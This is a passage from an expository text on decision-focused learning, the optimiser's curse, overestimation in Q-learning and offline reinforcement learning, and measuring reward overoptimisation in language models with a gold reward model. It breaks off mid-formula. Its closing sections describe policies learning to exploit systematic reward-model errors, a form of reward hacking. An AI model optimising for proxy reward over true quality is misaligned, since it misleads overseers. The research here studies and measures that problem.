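With uniform demand, the best order costs the shop 0.90 a day on average, and the fitted-mean rule costs it 1.30, however many days of data the shop has. The fitted model predicts a cost of 2.30, so the shop does better than the analyst expected and the optimism gap is negative. An analyst who looked only for disappointing results would not notice that the orders are too large.

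### Why maximum likelihood wins when the model is right

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds for a wide class of problems with smooth expected costs. If the family is well-specified, the regret of all three procedures shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the comparison is between the limiting distributions of $n$ times the regret. For every threshold $t$,

$$P(nR_{\text{estimate-then-optimise}}>t)\;\le\;P(nR_{\text{integrated}}>t)\;\le\;P(nR_{\text{sample average}}>t)$$

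in the limit of large $n$. This relation is called *stochastic dominance*, and it is stronger than a comparison of averages, because the better procedure is also less likely to produce a regret above any given size. In the shop with exponential demand and 100 days of data, the probability of a regret above $0.05m$ is about 17% for the fitted-mean rule and 29% for the end-to-end rule.

The proof starts from the fact that expected cost is flat at its minimum. If $\theta_0$ is the true parameter, the first derivative of $v(w_\theta)$ is zero there, and a small error in $\theta$ produces a regret of roughly

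$$R(w_\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $v(w_\theta)$ at $\theta_0$. The two procedures that use a model share the same $H$, so they differ only in how widely their estimates of $\theta$ scatter around the truth. In large samples both estimates are approximately normal and centred on $\theta_0$. A classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance among estimators of this kind. Its estimates therefore scatter least in every direction, and a quadratic function of a less scattered normal variable is stochastically smaller.

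The integrated procedure beats sample average approximation for a different reason. It considers only decisions that are optimal under some member of the family, and when the family is right, this excludes many bad decisions that could look good because of noise. If every decision corresponds to exactly one parameter value, as in the shop example, the restriction excludes nothing and the two procedures perform equally well.

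Under misspecification, the regrets no longer all shrink to zero. With unlimited data, sample average approximation finds the best decision, and the integrated procedure finds the best decision that the model family can recommend. Estimate-then-optimise finds the decision recommended by the distribution in the family closest to the truth in KL divergence, which is never better than the integrated procedure's decision and is often worse. This reverses the well-specified ranking, although some methods may tie. The straight-line dose model is an extreme case because every positive slope recommends a dose of 1 and every negative slope a dose of 0. Both doses are useless, so training the slope on outcomes could not have helped.

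Elmachtoub and colleagues checked the reversal in simulations with as few as 10 observations. In one, a shop orders five products, a missed sale costs 5 and an unsold unit costs 1. Demand for product $j$ is normal with mean $3j$ and variance 1. The well-specified model knows the variances and knows that the means are $j\theta$, so it has a single unknown. With samples of 10 to 50 observations, estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest at every sample size. The theorem's formulas show how far apart they should be: average regrets of about $0.75/n$, $1.67/n$ and $8.3/n$, against a minimum cost of 7.5. The last figure is five times the one before it because sample average approximation has to estimate five separate order quantities. (The formula for $\hat\theta$ in the paper's appendix divides total demand by $15n$, which is slightly noisier than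 true maximum likelihood. It raises the first figure to about $0.92/n$ and leaves the order unchanged.)

In the misspecified version, the model assumes variances of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products. The order of the procedures reversed at every sample size. With unlimited data, regret would settle at about 1.6 for estimate-then-optimise and 1.3 for the integrated procedure. End-to-end training removes only a fifth of the loss here, because changing $\theta$ moves all five orders together and cannot correct five separate mistakes. The same reversal appeared when the shop had room for only 40 units in total, and, for the two procedures that use a model, when demand for a single product depended on two observed conditions. (Plain sample average approximation is useless with observed conditions, because it can memorise the best decision for each past day and has nothing to say about a new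 one.)

The portfolio simulation has two assets, with expected returns of 12 and 15 and variances of 3 and 6. The investor maximises expected return minus 0.7 times the variance. The misspecified model swaps the two variances, and this again reversed the order of the procedures in 100 repetitions with 10 to 50 observations. The best portfolio puts 43% in the first asset, but an investor who estimates the expected returns correctly and uses the swapped variances puts in only 10%. End-to-end training can still reach 43%, but only if the model treats the first asset as earning 1.2 more than the second, when it really earns 3 less. These distorted returns produce the right portfolio but would badly mislead anyone who read them as forecasts.

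### How wrong a model has to be

The theorem compares procedures with unlimited data, where it favours end-to-end training in almost every real problem, because almost every model is slightly misspecified. With limited data, a small mistake in the model can matter less than noise.

The shop gives a rough break-even point. Suppose the fitted-mean rule would miss the best order by $d$ even with unlimited data, and that the variances are close to those for exponential demand. Average regret is then proportional to $d^2+5.3m^2/n$ for the fitted-mean rule and $9m^2/n$ for the end-to-end rule. The two are equal when

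$$d=\sqrt{3.7}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt n}\approx1.9\,\frac{m}{\sqrt n}.$$

Forecasting first is better if the model's error moves the order by less than about 8% with 100 days of data, or less than 1% with 10,000 days. The analyst will not know $d$, but can calculate from past demands what any order would have cost, and so can compare the two rules on days that neither has used.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, turn this kind of comparison into a general theory. They let the distance between the true distribution and the model family shrink like $n^{-\alpha}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, a mathematical device that keeps the model's error and the sampling noise comparable in size. When $\alpha>1/2$, the model's error is negligible next to the noise, and estimate-then-optimise is best. When $\alpha<1/2$, the model's error dominates, and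 sample average approximation is best. The integrated procedure ranks between the other two in both cases.

At $\alpha=1/2$ the two errors are of the same order, and no procedure is always best. Estimate-then-optimise has the smallest variance and the largest bias, sample average approximation has the largest variance and the smallest bias, and the integrated procedure is between them on both. In simulations by Lan and colleagues of a newsvendor problem with several products, the integrated procedure had the lowest regret in this case, though the theory does not guarantee that result.

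The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose the model family consists of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, and the true density is proportional to $(1+tz)e^{-z^2/2}$ where $1+tz$ is positive, and zero elsewhere. This density is not normal for any $t>0$. But when $t$ is small, $1+tz$ is close to $e^{tz}$, and multiplying by $e^{tz}$ shifts a normal distribution by $t$. Fitting the mean therefore corrects almost all of the error, and the effect on the decision is negligible compared with sampling noise. Lan and colleagues prove that the same is true whenever changing the model's parameters could move it in the direction of the error.

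An earlier paper from the same group, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to the advantages of end-to-end training. It splits regret into a constant part, a part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and a part that shrinks like $1/n$. The constant part is never larger for end-to-end training than for estimate-then-optimise. The $1/\sqrt n$ part vanishes for end-to-end training, because it converges to the parameter value where expected cost is lowest, and cost is flat there. Under misspecification, estimate-then-optimise usually converges to a value where cost is not flat, so noise in the estimate directly affects cost.

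The shop with uniform demand shows both effects. Around an order of 2.30, each extra unit adds 1 to the cost. After 100 days the fitted-mean rule's order has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so its regret is typically between 0.27 and 0.53, compared with an average of 0.009 for the end-to-end rule. Forecasting first can still have the smaller $1/n$ part of the regret when the model is nearly right. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) regard this as a minor advantage under misspecification, and the advantage they can prove is a lower chance of very large regrets. Lan and colleagues find an advantage for forecasting first when the model's error is smaller than the noise, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis.

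These results assume that the data single out one best parameter value. Large neural networks violate this assumption because many settings of their weights can produce the same decisions. The theorems are therefore at most a guide to what happens when developers choose between a separate reward model and direct preference training. Even for simpler models, a well-specified family may need so many parameters that its estimates are very noisy. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a small, slightly wrong model may then be the better choice.

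### Choosing between routes

The shop's expected cost changes smoothly with its order, but a driver's choice of route can switch abruptly. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed the decision loss, $\ell(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c)$, which they call the "smart predict-then-optimise" loss, for problems like the driver's, where the cost is a sum of unknown numbers, each multiplied by a component of the decision. Doubling every forecast leaves the loss unchanged, because the ranking of routes stays the same, while doubling every true time doubles the loss. The loss is also asymmetric, so swapping the forecasts and the true times can change it. If two routes take 1 and 5 minutes and the forecasts are 3 and 2, the driver takes the slower route and loses 4 minutes. If the routes take 3 and 2 minutes and the forecasts are 1 and 5, the driver again takes the slower route but loses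 only 1 minute.

Accurate forecasts guarantee a small loss. Adding and subtracting the forecasts gives

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=(c-\hat c)^\top\big(w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c)\big)+\hat c^\top\big(w^*(\hat c)-w^*(c)\big).$$

The last term cannot be positive, because $w^*(\hat c)$ is the fastest route according to the forecasts. The loss is therefore at most the first term, which for two separate routes is no more than the sum of the errors in their forecast times. However, a very inaccurate forecast causes no loss if it ranks the routes correctly.

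Linear costs also make forecasting easier than it is for the shop, because the expected time on a route depends only on the average travel times $\mu=\mathbb E[c]$. The forecaster needs to know nothing else about the distribution, and Liu can write the expected loss of a forecast, beyond the unavoidable loss from bad luck, as $\ell(\hat c,\mu)$.

End-to-end training is at an even greater disadvantage here when the forecasting model is right. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that regret can then shrink significantly faster with forecasting first than with methods that optimise decisions directly. Their proof uses the fact that near-ties between the best decisions cannot be arbitrarily common in any particular problem.

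A calculation with two routes shows why near-ties matter. Suppose the average difference in travel time changes steadily with some condition $x$, such as rainfall, and crosses zero at a threshold where the driver should switch routes. A well-specified forecast of the difference has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so it leads to the wrong route only on days when the true difference is smaller than that error. Such days make up a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the total, and on each the wrong route adds at most about $1/\sqrt n$ to the expected travel time, so the average regret is of order $1/n$.

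Suppose the analyst instead picks the threshold that would have given the lowest total travel time in the past. Moving the threshold by a small amount $s$ changes the route on about $ns$ days, and the average difference in travel time on those days is about $s$. The right threshold therefore has an advantage of about $ns^2$ in total, while the random variation in total travel time over those days is about $\sqrt{ns}$. The advantage exceeds the random variation only when $s$ is larger than about $n^{-1/3}$. Regret is proportional to $s^2$, so it shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. Leaving constants aside, regret after 1,000 days is about 0.001 for the forecaster and 0.01 for the analyst who picks the threshold directly.

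The advantage of forecasting first depends on the model placing the threshold correctly. In Liu's example of two routes, the least-squares line put it in the wrong place, and more data would not have corrected the error. End-to-end training does better in that case, even though it converges more slowly.

An analyst can also borrow from both approaches. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, keep a squared-error loss but build into it the two scaling properties of the decision loss:

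$$\|c\|\,\Big\|\hat c-\frac{c}{\|c\|}\Big\|^2.$$

Dividing $c$ by its length $\|c\|$ makes the model predict only the relative sizes of the costs, which are all the choice depends on. Multiplying by $\|c\|$ gives more weight to cases where a bad choice costs more. Because training never calls a solver, it was 4 to 100 times faster than the other decision-focused methods in the paper's shortest-path tests.

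Their tests use linear models and make the true relationship progressively less linear. On a grid with 40 stretches of road, the new loss beat the decision-focused methods when the relationship was linear and remained competitive when it was strongly curved. In a problem of choosing among 16 items with limits on weight and volume, it did much better than both ordinary squared error and the decision-focused methods with 100 to 400 training examples and little or moderate curvature. It beat squared error even when the relationship was linear, which is consistent with the theorem because the random variation in the items' values grew with the values themselves, so squared error was not maximum likelihood. The theorem's guarantee applies to maximum likelihood, so an analyst who forecasts first with a convenient loss may not get the full benefit.

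### Forecasting the wrong quantity

Forecasting first can also fail when every forecast is correct. Suppose a trader can take a job that pays 1.5 a day or run a stall on the beach, where income is the number of customers multiplied by what each one spends. On one day in 100 the weather is perfect and both numbers are 100. On other days both are 0, so each number averages 1. A forecaster who predicts the two averages and multiplies them expects the stall to earn 1 a day, so the trader takes the job. But the stall earns $100\times100/100=100$ a day on average. If perfect days become rarer and better in the same proportion, the loss grows without limit.

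*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasting first with end-to-end training. An analyst who forecasts first has to decide in advance which features of an uncertain quantity to predict, and usually predicts averages. End-to-end training can pick up whatever features affect the decision. The paper constructs cases in which forecasting first is unboundedly worse than end-to-end training, and others in which it is optimal. It also connects the difference to the *price of correlation*, an existing concept in optimisation that measures the ratio by which costs can rise when a planner treats related quantities as independent.

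The trader can avoid this mistake without end-to-end training, either by forecasting the stall's income directly or by modelling customers and spending in a way that allows for the weather's effect on both. Both methods, like end-to-end training, need enough past days to include several perfect ones. The repair is harder in other problems. Liu describes ordering problems with several products in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order, so the analyst has to forecast the whole distribution, including how demand for one product varies with demand for another.

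## How noise enters end-to-end training

End-to-end training removes the separate forecast but still chooses among options using noisy scores. The options are now decision rules, one for each setting of the model's parameters, and each rule's score is how well it would have done on past data. Some rules score well only because they happen to suit the sample, a kind of overfitting that Rychener and colleagues describe as the optimiser's curse. Noise also enters through the outcomes that training uses to judge each decision and, when decisions have long-run consequences, through the learner's estimates of what will happen later.

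### Why the training score is too good

In the shop example, end-to-end training picks the order that would have been cheapest over the past $n$ days. Let $\bar c_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_i c(w,z_i)$ be the average past cost of decision $w$, and let $\hat w$ be the decision that minimises it. For a decision fixed in advance, $\bar c_n(w)$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost $v(w)$. For $\hat w$ it is too low on average:

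$$\mathbb E\big[\min_w \bar c_n(w)\big]\;\le\;\min_w \mathbb E\big[\bar c_n(w)\big]\;=\;\min_w v(w)\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[v(\hat w)\big].$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average input. It applies here because the minimum of a list of numbers is a concave function of the list. In plainer terms, the lowest average cost in any sample is no higher than the average cost of the truly best decision in that sample, so the same is true on average over samples. The last step holds because no decision has a lower expected cost than the best one. The argument works for any kind of $w$, including the weights of a neural network, as long as training finds the minimum.

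With exponential demand of mean 1 and 100 days of data, the chosen order has an average training cost of about 2.26, but its expected cost is 2.35. The best possible order has an expected cost of 2.30. The optimism gap is therefore about 0.09, and about half of it is regret.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a formula for this gap and subtract an estimate of it from the training score. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted parameters and $\theta^*$ the value they would reach with unlimited data. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the cost on a day with outcome $z$ with respect to the parameters, taken at $\theta^*$. The *influence function* $\mathrm{IF}(z)$ is the rate at which the fitted parameters move as the observation $z$ gets a little more weight. In large samples, $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ is approximately $\frac1n\sum_j \mathrm{IF}(z_j)$, so moving from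 $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$ changes the training score, to first order, by

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j g(z_i)^\top\,\mathrm{IF}(z_j).$$

When $i$ and $j$ are different days, the two factors are independent and the influence averages zero, so these terms vanish on average. The $n$ terms with $i=j$ remain. They capture how much each day's data moved the decision that the same day then helps to grade. A new day has had no such influence, and the second-order effects are the same for old and new days, so

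$$\mathbb E\big[v(w_{\hat\theta})\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[\text{training score}\big]-\frac1n\,\mathbb E\big[g(z)^\top\,\mathrm{IF}(z)\big].$$

In end-to-end training the product is usually negative, because training on each day's data moves the parameters towards decisions that would have had a low cost on that day. The correction therefore raises the estimated cost. The criterion estimates the product from the same data, without retraining the model. In large samples it agrees closely with *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which retrains the model $n$ times, each time omitting one observation and testing on it. If the cost is the negative log-likelihood of a well-specified model, the correction is the number of parameters divided by $n$. This special case is the Akaike information criterion of 1974, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

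The formula also explains why forecasting first can give a less inflated score. In the shop, the fitted-mean rule's cost on its own past data is too low by about 0.053, compared with 0.09 for the end-to-end rule. Each day still moves the average, but by an amount less closely tied to that day's cost.

Iyengar and colleagues found a larger difference in simulated portfolios of ten assets, chosen using 50 observations. The training score was too good by 0.091 when end-to-end training could set every weight freely, and by 0.036 when all the weights had to be equal. It was too good by 0.030 when forecasting came first, even though the forecasting model had 20 parameters and wrongly treated the assets as independent. With free weights, the criterion overestimated the true cost by only 0.005, while five-fold cross-validation overestimated it by 0.025 because it trains on only four fifths of the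 data at a time.

Inflated scores can also lead to a bad choice of training procedure, because the least restricted procedure always looks best on its own training data. In another of the simulations, an investor had to choose how tightly to limit the portfolio weights. The uncorrected score identified the best limit in 6% of 200 trials, the criterion in 65%, and ten-fold cross-validation in 63%, though cross-validation took about ten times as much computation.

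The correction does not change the decision a procedure recommends. It also requires a smooth cost function with a well-defined curvature at the optimum, so routing problems need smoothing first. Iyengar and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable for neural networks with more parameters than the data can determine, because estimates of influence become unstable.

### Decisions that look best in hindsight

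The decision loss for routes, $c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c)$, compares the chosen route with the one that turned out fastest that day. In *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) argue that this comparison biases training towards decisions with highly variable outcomes.

In their example, every decision has an independent cost, symmetrically distributed around an average of 0, so all decisions are equally good. There are $n_h$ decisions with a high variance and $n_l$ with a variance close to 0. A low-variance decision can come out cheapest only if every high-variance cost is above 0, which happens with probability $(1/2)^{n_h}$. The low-variance decisions share that probability equally, and the high-variance decisions share the rest:

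$$P(\text{a given low-variance decision is cheapest})=\frac{1}{n_l}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{n_h},\qquad P(\text{a given high-variance one is})=\frac1{n_h}\Big(1-\Big(\frac12\Big)^{n_h}\Big).$$

With five high-variance and five low-variance decisions, each high-variance decision is cheapest on 19.4% of days and each low-variance one on 0.6%. Schutte and colleagues reason that training therefore updates the forecasts for high-variance decisions more often and leaves those for low-variance decisions less accurate.

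Choosing a volatile decision does not raise the expected cost in this example, because the averages are equal. In general, the exact decision loss would not favour volatile decisions, because the hindsight benchmark $c^\top w^*(c)$ does not depend on the forecast. With unlimited data, the forecast with the lowest average loss therefore also has the lowest expected cost. But researchers usually train on smoother substitutes, whose gradients include the hindsight-best decision.

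One substitute, the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss, has the gradient

$$w^*(c)-\mathbb E_\zeta\big[w^*(\hat c+\zeta)\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is random noise added to the forecast. On average, this gradient is zero when the noisy forecast picks each decision exactly as often as that decision is best in hindsight. Suppose a steady route has a cost of exactly 0 and three volatile routes have independent normal costs with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The steady route is cheapest on 16% of days and each volatile route on 28%. The trained forecast will therefore rate the volatile routes as cheaper, and the driver will lose 0.1 a day on average, even with unlimited data.

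The other substitute, the SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, has the gradient $2\big[w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big]$. If costs are symmetric around their average $\mu$, then $2\mu-c$ has the same distribution as $c$, so the two terms cancel on average when the forecast is correct ($\hat c=\mu$). Noise then does harm mainly because the sample is finite.

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that rely less on the single best decision in hindsight.

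- *The robust optimisation loss* compares the chosen decision with the one that would have the lowest worst-case cost if the recorded costs were somewhat wrong. In the experiments, each cost could be off by up to 50%, with a limit on the total error.
- *The top-k loss* compares the chosen decision with the average of the $k$ best decisions in hindsight, with $k=10$ in the experiments.
- *The nearest-neighbour loss* finds the $k$ training examples with the most similar conditions and averages the regret over their outcomes, after mixing each with the example's own outcome. The experiments used $k=10$ and equal weights in the mixture. An average of $k$ independent outcomes from the same conditions has only $1/k$ of the variance of one outcome, although neighbours with different conditions introduce some bias.

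They tested these losses on three problems: finding the shortest path across a 10-by-10 grid, planning a round trip through 20 places, and scheduling machines to minimise electricity costs using historical prices. In the first two, they multiplied each cost by random noise that ranged from zero to ±100%. All the models were linear, though the true relationship in those two problems was strongly curved. The table gives regret on test data as a percentage of the best cost in hindsight. Much of this regret is unavoidable when there is a lot of noise.

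| Problem and noise | Training examples | Trained for accuracy | SPO+ | SPO+ with neighbours | Fenchel-Young | Fenchel-Young with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, none | 100 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Shortest path, ±100% | 100 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Shortest path, ±100% | 1,000 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| Round trip, ±100% | 100 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |
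| Round trip, ±100% | 1,000 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Scheduling, highest noise | 100 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 8.6 |

On the shortest-path problem with 100 very noisy examples, the ordinary Fenchel-Young loss did no better than training for accuracy, but using neighbours restored the advantage of end-to-end training. Under heavy noise, using neighbours also helped this loss more than it helped SPO+, as expected from the difference between the two losses' gradients.

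On the first two problems, with 100 examples, the robust losses did significantly better than their ordinary counterparts in 24 of 36 comparisons and never significantly worse. With 1,000 examples, they did better in 13 and worse in 4, three of them on the noise-free shortest-path problem. On the scheduling problem, only two differences were significant, both favouring a robust loss, but the price history was too short for a strong test. The robust losses are therefore most useful when data are scarce or noisy, and can give worse results when the recorded outcomes are exact.

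Other evidence suggests that end-to-end models overfit to particular decisions. In a small constructed problem, *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) found that an unregularised model could learn to avoid a certain solution on every training example while still choosing it on some validation examples. Regularising the predicted costs reduced regret.

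Training for accuracy as well as decision quality can make training more stable. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that the decision loss was nearly flat in most directions in a portfolio problem. In a budget-allocation problem, its gradient often pointed against the gradient of the prediction error and was typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller, so prediction error would dominate if the two were simply added. Their method scales both gradients to the same length and, in one version, gradually reduces the weight on prediction error. It had lower regret than the other methods they tried on three problems. By contrast, Schutte and colleagues report that earlier attempts to add a fixed prediction-error penalty improved forecasts but not decisions, so how the two are combined seems to matter.

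Protection against noise has to apply to the decision, not only to the regression. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) trained models on data with corrupted inputs. Models trained with an end-to-end loss designed to keep decisions good despite the corruption had an average decision loss of 10.3, compared with 32.5 for those trained with SPO+. Models that made only the regression robust, by penalising large coefficients, had decision losses mostly between 38 and 85. The robust losses of Schutte and colleagues all aim for low average regret, whereas *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a forecast to reduce the average regret in the worst cases.

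### Estimates that feed later estimates

A shop learns the cost of today's order by the evening. A game player may not learn for hundreds of moves whether a move was good, so a learning system has to estimate its long-run value. *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the method moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

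$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Even if every recorded reward is exact, the target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimiser's curse operates inside the training loop.

Suppose that $s'$ offers $m$ actions of equal value, and that the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$. All $m$ errors are below $t$ with probability $\big(\frac{t+e}{2e}\big)^m$. The largest of $m$ independent draws from an interval lies, on average, a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the way along it, so the average overestimate is

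$$-e+2e\,\frac{m}{m+1}=e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The overestimate from a single step is a third of $e$ with two actions and $0.82e$ with ten. Training then uses the inflated value to estimate the value of the previous situation, and uses that estimate for the situation before it. If every situation offers ten equally good actions and the errors stay the same size, the overestimate levels off at a value $B$ that satisfies $B=\gamma(B+0.82e)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, $B\approx7.4e$, about nine times the overestimate from a single step.

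A uniform overestimate of this kind does not change which action looks best. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that the harm comes from differences in overestimation between actions. For example, if one move leads to a situation with ten equally good actions and another to a situation with only two, the first looks better by about $0.49e$ before discounting, even when the two moves are equally good. Such a difference causes regret when it leads the system to choose a worse action.

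In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. To update $Q_1$, the method uses $Q_1$ to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big).$$

Double Q-learning keeps two value estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. To update $Q_1$, it uses $Q_1$ to choose the next action and $Q_2$ to estimate that action's value. To update $Q_2$, it swaps their roles. An overestimate in $Q_1$ can still determine the choice, but it no longer inflates the value. This is similar to choosing an option with one part of the data and evaluating it with another, and it has a similar drawback. If $Q_2$ is unbiased and independent of $Q_1$, its estimate equals the true value of the chosen action on average. The method can therefore underestimate the value of the best action, because $Q_1$ sometimes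 chooses a worse one.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, brought part of this idea to a neural network called DQN, which had learned to play Atari video games. They found that DQN's overestimates were more common and more severe than researchers had recognised. Their version, Double DQN, lets the current network choose the action and an older copy of the same network evaluate it. It reduced the overestimates and played better.

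But an older copy of the network shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared predicted values with the returns the network actually earned and found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained one network with shared internal layers to produce two sets of estimates, each using the other to evaluate its choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved scores in 47, and raised a summary score across all the games by 31%.

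Making the estimators more independent reduced overestimation further but did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the improvement in the summary score fell to 23%. Giving each network its own half of the stored experience lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse on a set of 11 games. Independent estimators share less of what they learn, so a smaller optimism gap can come with more regret.

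### Actions missing from the data

A system that can act in its environment can correct some overestimates, because it tries the actions it overrates and observes the results. *Offline reinforcement learning* lacks this check because it works from a fixed set of records, such as past treatments or robot movements. The network still produces a value for every action, including actions that the records never show in a given situation. Researchers call errors in the values of these unrecorded actions *extrapolation error*. *SMAC* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy picks an unrecorded action with an inflated value, that value enters a training target, and the higher target leads the policy to pick similar actions more often.

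Even a few unrecorded actions can be enough for one to be overestimated and look better than a recorded action. Suppose one action is estimated from the records to be worth 1, and nine unrecorded actions are worth 0 but have estimates with independent errors spread evenly between −2 and 2. Each unrecorded estimate has a 25% chance of exceeding 1, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.75^9$, or about 92%. More records of the first action would make its estimate more precise but would not correct the other nine.

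Offline methods mostly deal with this problem by staying close to the data or by lowering the values of unfamiliar actions. The first approach trains the policy to choose actions like the recorded ones, or uses only such actions when computing targets. *VGAS* (2026) describes a version similar to best-of-n, in which a model trained to imitate the data proposes several actions and the system takes the one with the highest estimated value. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing targets from actions whose values are less uncertain, so large errors are less likely to spread.

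*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes the second approach. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this method, which in its basic form adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy $\pi$ favours and raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy's action distribution matches that of the records, the two terms cancel. A larger $\alpha$ makes the method more conservative.

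In the example of the nine unrecorded actions, subtracting 0.5 from each of their estimates reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 92% to 70%, and subtracting 2 eliminates it. But if one of the actions were really worth 1.5, subtracting 2 would leave it only a 12.5% chance of beating the recorded action. We cannot tell from the records whether such an action exists, so the right amount of pessimism depends on outside knowledge or further trials.

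### The errors that remain

End-to-end training can correct for noise in the information a decision depends on. Rychener and colleagues consider an operator who schedules power stations using a noisy meter at a wind farm. If the farm's output and the meter's noise are independent and normal, the average output for a given reading follows the shrinkage formula for noisy estimates. They prove that the standard end-to-end algorithm approximately learns the decision with the lowest expected cost given the reading. If output averages 100, output and noise have equal variances and the meter reads 140, the trained rule schedules for an output that averages 120, without being given the variances. An optimiser that treated the reading as exact would schedule for 140. Fitting a forecasting model to past readings and outputs would also learn the correction, so the benefit comes from having records of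 actual output.

Such records would also solve the problem in the earlier example, where one of ten noisy options worth 0 usually appears better than an exactly measured option worth 0.5. A rule trained on enough outcomes would learn that high estimates for the noisy options do not lead to better outcomes. End-to-end training can also recover some or all of the loss from a misspecified forecasting model.

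Noise in the recorded outcomes is still a problem, because training selects rules that happen to fit it. In the smooth problems that Iyengar and colleagues analyse, the resulting optimism shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. More data of the same kind will not remove the overestimates for actions missing from the records, or the preference for volatile decisions that some substitute losses create.

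More data will not remove a systematic error in the outcomes. Suppose the recorded score for output $y$ in situation $x$ is $R(x,y)+b(x,y)$ plus noise that averages zero, where $R$ is the true reward and $b$ is an error that recurs each time $y$ appears in $x$. With more records and a more flexible model, training comes closer to maximising $R+b$, and so increasingly favours outputs for which $b$ is large. New records from the same source contain the same $b$, so only a separate measurement of the true reward can reveal the error.

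## Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

For a language model, the most direct way to measure true reward is to ask people which responses they prefer, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. A few such tests can show that optimisation has gone too far, but tracing how true reward rises and then falls takes far more labels.

The margin of error in measuring how often people prefer a policy's responses to those of the reference policy is about $1.96\sqrt{0.25/N}$ for $N$ comparisons, so a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 2,400. Measuring 20 points on the curve for each of ten reward models would take about 480,000 comparisons, more than seven times as many as Stiennon and colleagues published. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also points out that human evaluation is too slow to follow a training run.

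### A model in place of the labellers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the true reward. This *gold reward model* can score any number of responses cheaply. The experiment had four steps.

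1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written answers, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside a tenth for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the comparisons. The proxies learned which response had won but not the gold scores.
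4. They optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

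Best-of-n does not require new samples for every value of $n$. The researchers draw a large pool of $N$ responses, order them by proxy score and calculate the average result over all possible subsets of size $n$. The response ranked $i$ from the bottom wins a subset if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. If $G_{(i)}$ is its gold score, the estimate is

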